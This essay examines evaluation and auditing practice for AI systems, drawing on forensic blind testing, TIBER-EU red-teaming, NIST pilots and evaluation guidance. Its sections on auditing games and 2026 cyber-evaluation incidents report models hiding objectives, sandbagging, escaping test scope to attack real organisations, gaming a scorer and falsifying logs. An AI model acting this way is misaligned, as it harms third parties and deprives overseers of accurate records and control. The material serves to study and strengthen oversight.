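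The researchers also found that having a second participant independently examine the same pairs would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions, as the Office of the Inspector General notes. This is encouraging evidence for blind verification, but there were only six false matches, and possibly none was as easy to mistake for a match as Mayfield's print. The participants knew they were in a study and may have been more careful or cautious than usual.

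The Houston Forensic Science Center hides tests in its ordinary casework. Its quality staff create mock cases with known answers and submit them as if they came from the police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that staff submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

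Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, examined 376 fingerprints from 144 of Houston's blind test cases. Examiners made no false matches but did make other errors. When the true source was in the database, the search listed that person only 42 percent of the time, so most of these searches did not give examiners the right print to compare. A study in which examiners compare ready-made pairs can't detect this failure.

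Blind samples would be easier to create for some kinds of AI evaluation. METR's staff already read suspicious runs to decide whether a model cheated. A colleague could add ten runs with a known cheat and ten honest runs that look suspicious. If the staff caught seven of the ten cheats, METR would have reason to think its counts of cheating were too low. But it would need to repeat the test many times, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35 to 93 percent.

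### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers have tested AI auditors by giving a model a flaw and asking teams to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes the first well-known exercise of this kind. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, taught it to exploit most of the errors, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited the errors it had only read about.

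Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. All three found the objective by searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and studying its internals. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

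The result is weak evidence that auditors need deep access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with limited access. The exercise also used only one model, which had a flaw, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models. Some were sound, and others deliberately underperformed on tests under certain conditions, which is called sandbagging. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved sound models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore wrongly flag some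 sound models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a larger collection of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools over far more than four attempts. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent find the planted behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only required sending prompts, whereas the human team with similar access failed. The two results may be compatible, because the successful human teams could also search the training data.

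AuditBench mainly tests tools and AI agents, but a regulator could use the same approach to test an audit organisation. The regulator might supply five models, including two without planted flaws, and ask for a written judgement on each. It would need new models each time, since auditors could study published ones beforehand.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Auditors who find planted flaws in these exercises may still miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short burst of narrow training at the end, which may make it easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such training leaves traces in a model's internal activity even when the model is processing unrelated text. An auditor could learn to spot those traces without getting better at finding flaws that developed gradually. AuditBench supports this concern,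 because its agent found flaws more easily when researchers had planted them with fictional documents than with demonstrations of the behaviour. Since detection rates depend on how the flaws were planted, they are unlikely to apply unchanged to flaws that arise in ordinary training.

Planted flaws may also be much more common in these exercises than comparable natural flaws are in practice. Suppose an auditor detects 75 percent of flawed models and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If half the models in a test are flawed, about 88 percent of the models the auditor flags will be flawed. If only one model in 50 is flawed, the figure for the same auditor falls to about 13 percent.

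The objection matters less when a team fails the test. If a team can't find a planted flaw, its report that another model has no hidden flaws deserves little confidence. Some natural flaws could be easier to find than planted ones, since they might affect more of a model's behaviour, but the team would need to show that. Passing the test is therefore better used as a minimum requirement than as an estimate of how many real flaws an auditor will catch.

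Evaluators could also build tests from real mistakes. METR's old curve-fitting code would have made a good test for reviewers before March 2026, but anyone who has read the correction knows the answer. An organisation that finds a new error in its own work could give the uncorrected version to a few outside reviewers before announcing the correction. It should do this only if the delay is short and nobody is about to rely on the wrong result.

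## Scope, authorization and records in penetration testing and AI red-teaming

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and find weaknesses. Nobody knows in advance how many weaknesses a system has, so the testers' findings cannot be checked against a known answer, as a laboratory examiner's can be when the laboratory prepares the sample. AI red-teamers usually have the same problem. Penetration testers can also damage the systems they test. Their procedural standards mostly cover who has permitted which attacks, who can stop an attack and what record the testers leave.

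Testers and clients write these terms into the rules of engagement, for which NIST published a template in 2008. According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, the template covers scope, schedule, permitted techniques, data handling, emergency contacts and the signatures of the accountable people.

### An authorized attack on a European bank

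Under EU law, significant financial institutions must undergo a realistic attack at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) has adopted the TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) procedure for these tests. The steps below come from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

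Suppose a large bank called Marlow is due for a test. The authority in charge assigns a test manager, who oversees the test but does not run it. Marlow forms a small control team. Only this team, the board and very few others at the bank know about the test. The staff who defend Marlow's systems must not know, because the test partly checks whether they notice the attack.

The control team lists the functions whose failure would seriously harm the bank, such as payments, and the systems behind each one. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the attackers such as altering a payment record. If the team leaves a critical function out of the test, it must explain why in writing. Marlow's contract with the attackers lists what they may not do, including attacking systems outside the agreed scope and bribing, threatening or blackmailing staff.

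An outside intelligence firm then studies who might plausibly attack Marlow and how. The control team chooses at least three scenarios, which together must threaten service availability, data integrity and the confidentiality of information. One scenario can use a method no real attacker has tried. The attackers turn the scenarios into a plan that lists the methods they may and may not use.

The attack on Marlow's live systems lasts at least 12 weeks, with a progress meeting at least once a week. If one route fails, the attackers should devise another, although changes to the plan need approval. If they still haven't got past the outer defences in week five, the control team can let them in to test the systems behind. The ECB calls this a leg-up, and the team must log it. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage.

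| Stage | Main records | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Critical functions, systems, flags and reasons for omissions | Marlow's board and the test manager |
| Threat intelligence | Report on likely attackers, with scenarios | Control team and test manager |
| Attack plan | Allowed and forbidden methods, expected routes, schedule | Control team and test manager |
| Attack | Log of every action, weekly updates, leg-ups | Control team and test manager, then the defenders |
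| Closure | Attackers' report, defenders' report, summary, repair plan | Test manager |
| Attestation | Dates, functions tested and left untested, documents examined | Other authorities that rely on the test |

The attackers must report the routes that failed and the flags they never reached, as well as their successes. The defenders write a separate report on what they detected, and then both sides go through the attack step by step. If the attackers say they entered the payment system on 3 March, the defenders can check their own records for traces of the intrusion. An AI developer could similarly compare a red team's transcripts with its own server logs.

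At the end, the authority issues an attestation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), this confirms that the test followed the framework's rules. It does not certify that Marlow is secure. Banks do not pass or fail these tests, which the ECB describes as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

Regulators can easily review work done under TIBER-EU, but the public sees very little of it. The framework's effect on errors is harder to judge because it doesn't measure how many weaknesses the attackers miss. Its rules are probably most effective at preventing harm during testing, because someone approves each kind of attack in advance and someone else can stop it.

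AI red-teamers could not follow the whole procedure before a typical release, because it can take over a year and outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days. Preparation can take six months, intelligence and planning six to nine weeks, the attack at least 12 weeks, and closure at least 18 weeks. A developer and a red team could still agree on most of the rules of engagement before the model exists, and add only its version, tools and settings later.

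### Instructions and questionnaires in NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried a more modest set of procedures in its pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 51 red-teamers attacked the applications.

NIST (2025) gave red-teamers three scenarios. In the first, they tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series to a user who had asked for no spoilers. In the second, they tried to make a meal-planning application give a recipe with an ingredient the user couldn't eat. In the third, they tried to make a travel application confidently state something false, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

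These harmless tasks stood in for more dangerous ones, with television spoilers, for example, representing private or hazardous information. Evaluators can therefore publish the successful attacks without helping criminals, which makes the work much easier to review. However, construct validity is weaker, since developers may train a model to guard weapons information far more carefully than the ending of a television series.

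The instructions also counted it as a failure if an application revealed a spoiler or withheld harmless information about the programme. Without the second rule, an application that refused every request would have earned a perfect score.

Afterwards, each red-teamer filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they had needed, what strategy they had started with and whether they had changed it. The questionnaire also covered harmful outputs outside the scenario, which let them record discoveries that NIST had not anticipated.

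NIST had seven annotators assess 508 conversations from the pilot, including ones with ordinary users and ones that used fixed prompts, which let it check the red-teamers' claims of success. In 111 of 741 judgements (15 percent), the annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. If trained readers are this uncertain about recipes and spoilers, a red team's count of "successful attacks" on a subtler problem means little without the scoring rule and the conversations.

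The pilot also gave reason to doubt that red-teaming is always the hardest test. NIST scored risk from 0 to 10, and one meal-planning application averaged 3.39 when red-teamers tried to break it but 6.30 on a short list of fixed prompts about hamburgers. The list was too short for a precise estimate, and an average over conversations does not measure the worst failure.

### What a successful or failed attack shows

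A successful attack shows that a failure is possible under the test conditions, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* points out that even the claim that a failure is possible depends on details such as the model version, the active safeguards and the earlier turns of the conversation, so a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence. The finding may no longer hold if the developer later changes the model.

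A failed attack shows less than a successful one. Suppose a red team tries one type of attack 200 times without success. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that all 200 fail is 82 percent (0.999²⁰⁰). Someone who tries the same attack 5,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 200 failures also provide almost no evidence about other types of attack.

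Coverage is hard to state because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. A red team can say that it tested 12 topics in three languages, but not what fraction of the model's weaknesses it looked for. Using two teams helps somewhat. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 10, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 18, which leaves about 12.

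This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. If neither team has a Korean speaker, they can't learn anything from the overlap about weaknesses that appear only in Korean.

### The case for unstructured search

Many red-teamers worry that detailed rules will make their work predictable. They look for failures nobody has anticipated, so a list of required attacks would direct their attention elsewhere. A developer that knew the list could also train its model to resist those attacks but leave it vulnerable to others.

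A running log avoids this problem because it records attacks without prescribing them. A useful entry might read: "Goal: get the model to reveal another user's data. Two people, six hours, about 40 conversations, three approaches. None worked. English only." A reviewer learns far more from this than from "no privacy failures found". The attackers in a TIBER-EU test improvise for 12 weeks and still keep a fuller record than this.

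Red-teamers who know that a manager will use the records to count their failures may avoid strange ideas that probably won't work. The counts can also mislead, because a conversation of 40 messages could be one attempt or 40. Hours spent on each goal are harder to inflate by accident than the number of attempts. Transcripts may contain instructions that would help a criminal, so the team may have to limit access to a few reviewers and publish only a summary.

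The approval a team needs should depend on what it could damage. Marlow's attackers must get permission to change their plan because they work on systems that customers use every day. A red team attacking a sealed copy of a chatbot can safely change its plan every ten minutes, and should need permission only to involve another system or real people.

### AI agents that reached real organisations

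In 2026, several groups that tested AI agents' hacking abilities lost control of what the agents attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the first in April, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

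The models were searching for hidden information and mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a program a model had put online ran on 15 outside systems.

AISI reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

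These incidents were failures of test management, starting with authorization, whatever they also reveal about the models. Marlow can authorize an attack on itself, and Anthropic and Irregular could authorize one on their own practice systems, but nobody had asked the three affected organisations. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the models could search, whereas a human penetration tester would have had a contract listing the permitted targets.

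Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had instructions to use only one weakness in a practice target. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. Human testers who break their contract can lose their livelihood or go to prison. AI agents face no comparable penalty, so evaluators need to enforce the scope with technical barriers as well as write it down.

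Nobody had adequately checked the barriers in Anthropic's case. Before each test, a named person could have tried to open an ordinary website from inside the environment, which would very likely have exposed the open connection. This check takes minutes and requires little expertise, so it is among the strongest examples of a procedure that would reduce quality failures (Claim B). It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about.

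Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough either. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, as the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, because staff reading 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of picking any of the six. An automatic alert for any outside connection would have been much more likely to work, provided someone was on duty to respond.

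The tests also lacked a reliable way to stop. One model recognised that it had reached a real system and continued in all four of its runs. Another suspected this but then concluded otherwise. The newest model stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In any case, a test manager shouldn't rely on the model's judgement to stop a test, because the test is meant to show what an unfamiliar model will do.

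Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the organisations it could reach the following Monday. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not protect themselves until Anthropic told them. Rules of engagement could require notification within 24 hours, including at weekends, and name the person responsible for it.

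### What retained logs revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked mainly from records that OpenAI had kept. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

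They could also partly explain the motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Hugging Face's own records might have shown the intrusion, but not this reason for it. About 30 to 40 percent of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of the agents had such tasks. Faulty test items had distorted scores on other benchmarks, and in this case they helped to trigger an attack on a real company.

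To check whether the records were complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. Reviewers of any large red-team exercise could use the same method.

The researchers needed better records than they first received. OpenAI planned for two days on site and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later invited the researchers back twice and supplied a larger set, drawn from all the agents that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The researchers substantially revised their report after each return visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days, it would have been considerably less reliable,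 though it would have looked just as independent.

The agents had also falsified some records. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts showed actions or results that differed from what had happened. The falsified entries the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Evaluators who test capable agents therefore have to protect the log from the agents as well as from their own staff, and compare it with a second record from another system.

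The inquiry was much less informative about how OpenAI had managed the test. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned repairs. To judge those, outsiders would need records like those from a TIBER-EU test, including who approved the run, who checked the isolation, who was on watch and what they did after the first warning. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a full inquiry should cover which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes, and could take weeks or months.

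### What changed after the incidents

Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests for a shorter time, then resumed both with new safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most training of that general kind had resumed by 1 September and that OpenAI had also paused some model work.

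Of the new safeguards, an automatic real-time detector most directly addresses the three months of silence. Anthropic also announced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the same period. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). By the end of August it blamed both, and said the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, since one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. It also means a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the break-ins but left the behaviour undiscovered.

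Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will go outside its authorised scope. Evaluators could test their own monitoring in a similar way. A colleague could open a connection from the test environment to a harmless decoy site, without telling the staff on watch, and time how long they take to stop the run. Repeating this every few months would show whether the new monitoring works.

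## Step-by-step guidance for automated AI evaluations

Most AI evaluations carry much less risk than a hacking test. The evaluator sends a model a fixed set of questions, and software marks the answers. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives step-by-step guidance for this kind of evaluation. Public institutes from nine countries and the European Union published it in July 2026 for outside evaluators, and they expect automated tests to be among the first that new organisations run.

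The guidance covers only existing tests. It leaves out how to build a test and interpret the results, as well as red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. Most of the errors that organisations have found in their own evaluations therefore fall outside it. SWE-bench and METR's time-horizon tasks both test agents, and the faults in FrontierMath arose while it was being built. However, the network thinks many of the guidance's practices also suit tests of agents, and its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

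### Objective, construct and choice of test

An evaluator's first step, before choosing a test, is to write down why it is doing the evaluation, because the reason affects what it should measure. For example, a health ministry might want to know whether pharmacists could use a model to check for dangerous drug interactions. If the ministry wants the model to catch interactions that pharmacists miss, the most important figure is the share of dangerous combinations it catches. If pharmacists already ignore too many warnings, the share of the model's warnings that are justified matters more.

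Next, Tarn defines the construct, which is the specific ability it wants to measure. "Medical knowledge" is too vague. Tarn might choose "the ability to identify dangerous interactions between two prescription drugs" and state that this excludes herbal remedies and doses for children. It should also separate the construct from skills that could be confused with it. For example, a model that knows the drugs might still fail a question written in long, convoluted English because it misread the question. If the ministry later announces that the model is "safe for prescribing", anyone can read Tarn's written definition and see that Tarn measured something much narrower.

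Tarn then surveys the public benchmarks. For each one, it documents what the makers claim to measure, how well the evidence supports that claim, and whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or only something related to it. Multiple-choice exams for pharmacy students measure only something related, because customers' questions don't come with answer choices. Tarn also considers whether the model may have trained on the questions and whether they are hard enough. If every leading model scores 97 percent, the benchmark can't be used to rank them. Pharmacists' scores on the same questions would help the ministry judge whether a score of 50 percent is good or bad.

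The network also recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible, but it does not specify how many or who should do it. An evaluator could read five items and claim to have followed the advice. If 10 percent of the items are faulty, even a reader who recognises every fault would find none in those five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

Evaluators should decide separately whether to automate the marking. Software marks short factual answers most easily, so evaluators may favour questions with such answers over questions that test the ability they care about. Tarn could test whether the model can name an interaction when the ministry needs to know whether it can explain one. If Tarn uses another language model to mark the answers, it should have people mark a representative sample of them too. Suppose its pharmacists mark 100 answers and disagree with the software on eight. If the software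 marked all eight too high, the model's score on that sample is 8 points too high. If it marked four too high and four too low, the score is about right, although eight marks are wrong.

### Protocol and elicitation

The protocol has to suit the purpose. The network distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. Marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The conditions should also resemble real use as far as is practical. This property is called external validity, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to demonstrate it.

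Small choices in the protocol can have large effects on scores. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally the same evaluation commonly differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face investigated why the same model had received conflicting scores on a well-known benchmark. After a long search, they found that the testers had used different harnesses, the software that poses the questions and marks the answers. Recording the harness with each score would have saved them the search.

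Tarn should therefore record its prompts, the number of attempts, and how it combined them. It should note how much reasoning it let the model do, whether the developer's safeguards were on, and which company served the model, since some providers run a compressed version with weaker abilities. Running each question several times is also worthwhile because models can give different answers even with random sampling turned off.

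Elicitation creates a more subtle problem. Tarn will try several prompts to bring out the model's best performance, and it must not use the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests dividing the benchmark into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
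- a tuning set, with 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, with the remaining 20 to 30 percent, for the final score

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. They should record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded.

### Reporting the best of five prompts

Suppose Tarn ignores this advice. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent. Tarn writes five prompts, tries each on a different sample of 200 questions, and reports the highest score. The prompts are equally good, but Tarn doesn't know that.

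The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The five scores will scatter around 50 percent, and the highest will almost always be above it. With five independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

Expected overstatement = 1.16 × 3.5 ≈ 4.1 points

Tarn will therefore report about 54 percent on average, even though nothing was wrong with any of the five runs. The overstatement grows as Tarn tries more prompts, from about 2 points with two prompts to 5.4 with ten and 6.6 with twenty.

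A reader who sees only the winning score can't detect this. A log of all five runs might look like this:

| Prompt | Correct answers out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 49.0% |
| B | 109 | 54.5% |
| C | 93 | 46.5% |
| D | 104 | 52.0% |
| E | 101 | 50.5% |
| All five | 505 out of 1,000 | 50.5% |

The five scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Chance alone would produce about 3.5, so the scores are not evidence that prompt B is better than the others. A reviewer can therefore pool all 1,000 answers, which gives a score of 50.5 percent with a standard error of 1.6 points. Subtracting the expected overstatement of 4.1 points from Tarn's reported 54.5 percent gives nearly the same result, 50.4 percent. The subtraction requires only the number of prompts, but the reviewer needs all five scores to check whether the prompts look equally good.

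Elicitation is supposed to find the best prompt, so if prompt B really were better, pooling its score with the other four would understate what the model can do. These five scores are too noisy to rule out a real advantage of a few points. The best solution is to run prompt B again on new questions, and the three-way split includes this step. Tarn would use five questions for exploration and 750 for comparing prompts, then run the winner once on the last 245. The final score would have a standard error of 3.2 points and no upward bias from choosing the winner.

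Splitting works less well for small benchmarks. If Tarn had only 200 questions, its final run might use 50, with a standard error of 7 points. That could easily produce a bigger error than the one Tarn was trying to avoid. The network acknowledges that its percentages are rules of thumb and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to use every question for both purposes and publish the score for every prompt.

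Many evaluators would run all five prompts on the same questions. This reduces the overstatement, because a hard set of questions lowers all five scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected overstatement falls from 4.1 points to 2.9.

### Code, runs and debugging

The network gives only brief advice on code. Evaluators should number each version, build it from interchangeable parts, and document what it measures and its known limitations. Under the suggested numbering, a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 indicates a bug fix, and a change to 2.0.0 a significant redesign. If somebody later finds a bug, readers can use the version numbers to tell which results it affected. But version numbers would not have prevented METR's curve-fitting mistake, and none of the three practices includes running the code on made-up data with a known answer.

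When Tarn runs the evaluation, it should start with a small batch to check that everything works. It should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the marking, together with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code. Tarn should also label each log as coming from debugging, tuning or the final run. Without labels, it could run the final test three times and present the best attempt as the only one.

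Evaluators should keep debugging throughout the evaluation. This means reading transcripts, especially of failures and strange results, and looking for cases where the model found the answers online, misread the instructions or noticed that it was being tested. Software can search thousands of transcripts for these problems, provided people have checked its accuracy on a sample.

To detect a provider that is serving a weakened model, the network suggests comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating substantial discrepancies. An exploratory set of two to five questions is far too small for this. If the developer reports 80 percent accuracy and the weakened model's true accuracy is 60 percent, the weakened model will get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. A hundred questions from the tuning set would give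 a much clearer answer.

The comparison can also introduce a bias. If Tarn searches for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's, it will miss the ones that happened to make the scores agree. The FBI's verifiers had a similar problem when they knew a colleague had already matched the print to Mayfield. Tarn could reduce the bias by recording its own score before looking up the developer's, and by reading some randomly chosen transcripts as well as the strange ones.

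If Tarn follows every step, a reviewer will have the following records:

| Step | Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reason for the evaluation | Whether the report answers the original question |
| Construct | Definition and exclusions | Whether the conclusions go beyond what Tarn measured |
| Choice of test | Notes on each candidate benchmark | Whether Tarn overlooked a better one |
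| Protocol | Each change, with its reason and effect | Whether the changes favoured a particular result |
| Elicitation | Split of the questions, and all settings tried | Whether Tarn tuned on the questions it reported |
| Code | Version number and documentation | Which results a later bug fix affects |
| Running and tracking | Full logs, settings and run labels | Whether the marks are right and the final run was the only one |
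| Debugging | Problems, fixes and repeated runs | Whether Tarn looked equally hard for errors in both directions |

This is close to a complete set of records for review (Claim A), although Tarn could still leave out a run unless the developer or provider keeps a separate log of Tarn's use of the model. The network calls preregistration best practice too, but only in its glossary, and none of its steps include it. It defines preregistration as evaluators agreeing on their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. Such an agreement is harder for outsiders to verify than PREP-Eval's dated public deposit.

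The network doesn't say which practices evaluators should drop when they are short of time, an important question for a team with four days. The French member institute, INESIA, suggests working out which results would change the client's decision and starting with quick tests to see whether more are necessary, as UK AISI describes. This is sensible advice on which tests to run, but it doesn't cover which records to keep. Software can save transcripts, settings and version numbers with almost no effort, so evaluators have little reason to skip those even on a short job, but surveying every benchmark and having experts mark a sample take days.

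### NIST's two drafts

The network based its guidance partly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft released in January 2026. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the network was still citing that first draft in July. The draft covers agents as well as language models, and its intended readers also include companies that develop or use AI systems. The network left out the draft's third part, on analysing and reporting results.

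The two documents agree on a great deal, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In February, the network published a list of points its members agreed on, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the list reflected NIST's own work, including the draft. Some of the February points did not become steps in July, such as testing models in different languages and cultures and describing each evaluation separately in the report, both of which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

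In the third part of its draft, NIST advises evaluators to estimate the uncertainty in their results, consider publishing results for each question, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The advice on claims is the most relevant to North, which kept perfect records but wrongly concluded that a model posed little danger. North would have satisfied most of the network's steps, since its mistake was in interpreting the score.

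NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more depth. It applies a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of AI 800-2 among these documents. Its main objection is that evaluators usually measure how often a model succeeds but not how reliably it does so. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

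Suppose two models each score 70 percent on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on the same 70 tasks and always fails on the other 30. The other has a 70 percent chance of success on every task. A company could safely give the first model the 70 tasks it can do. A single run can't distinguish the two models, but if each task were run five times, the second model would succeed all five times on only about 17 tasks (0.7⁵).

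NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task. They are right that one run can't show reliability, but five runs cost about five times as much. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous may do better to spend the money on more kinds of task or on stronger elicitation.

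NIST's second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which it released for comment in August, is broader and less prescriptive. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts an AI system through a set of "events", which produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. The framework covers many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thinks it should be a useful change of perspective for leaders who rely on checklists.

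This flexibility helps organizations such as hospitals and banks, which need to know different things about their systems. But it also makes their results harder to compare and lets a company design an assessment that avoids its system's weak points. A reviewer would need to see why the company chose its events and what it left out, much as a European bank must explain in writing why it excluded a critical function from a TIBER-EU test.

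### What evaluators agree on

The network's guidance represents agreement among governments. A project called AI Evaluation Consensus looked for agreement among a larger group. Its head of methodology is David Manheim, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. In 2026 the project ran a Delphi study, in which participants rate a list of statements, see how the group responded, and rate them again. After two rounds, the 121 participants, who were in four groups, had reached consensus on 27 of 32 evaluation practices.

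The number of practices that pass depends partly on where the organisers set the threshold. With 121 participants, a 70 percent threshold would require 85 people to agree, and an 80 percent threshold would require 97. Counting different kinds of participants together can also hide one group's opposition. If the groups were of equal size, a practice could get nearly 75 percent support even if one entire group opposed it.

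The choice of practices matters too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review of evaluation practices. Researchers were already using the review in a Delphi study on evaluation standards, apparently this one. Two reviewers worked on each step, but the review relied on highly cited work and may under-represent new or marginal views, as noted in its own discussion. The participants might never have seen a useful practice that few people had written about.

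Participants were split on pilot runs and on pre-run checks that outsiders can verify. There are strong arguments for both. A pilot can reveal a broken task before it affects any results, and a recorded check before Anthropic's hacking tests would very likely have exposed the open internet connection. But people might reasonably hesitate to make either practice standard, because a pilot takes time and uses up questions, and outsiders can verify a check only if they have some access to the test environment, which the developer may not want to give.

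Agreement on the other 27 practices is useful to anyone writing a standard, because evaluators are more likely to follow rules they already accept. But this agreement is not evidence that the practices reduce errors (Claim B). For example, few people would have objected to the expert review of SWE-bench Verified in 2024, yet it missed at least 82 faulty problems.

### Whether a checklist improves tests

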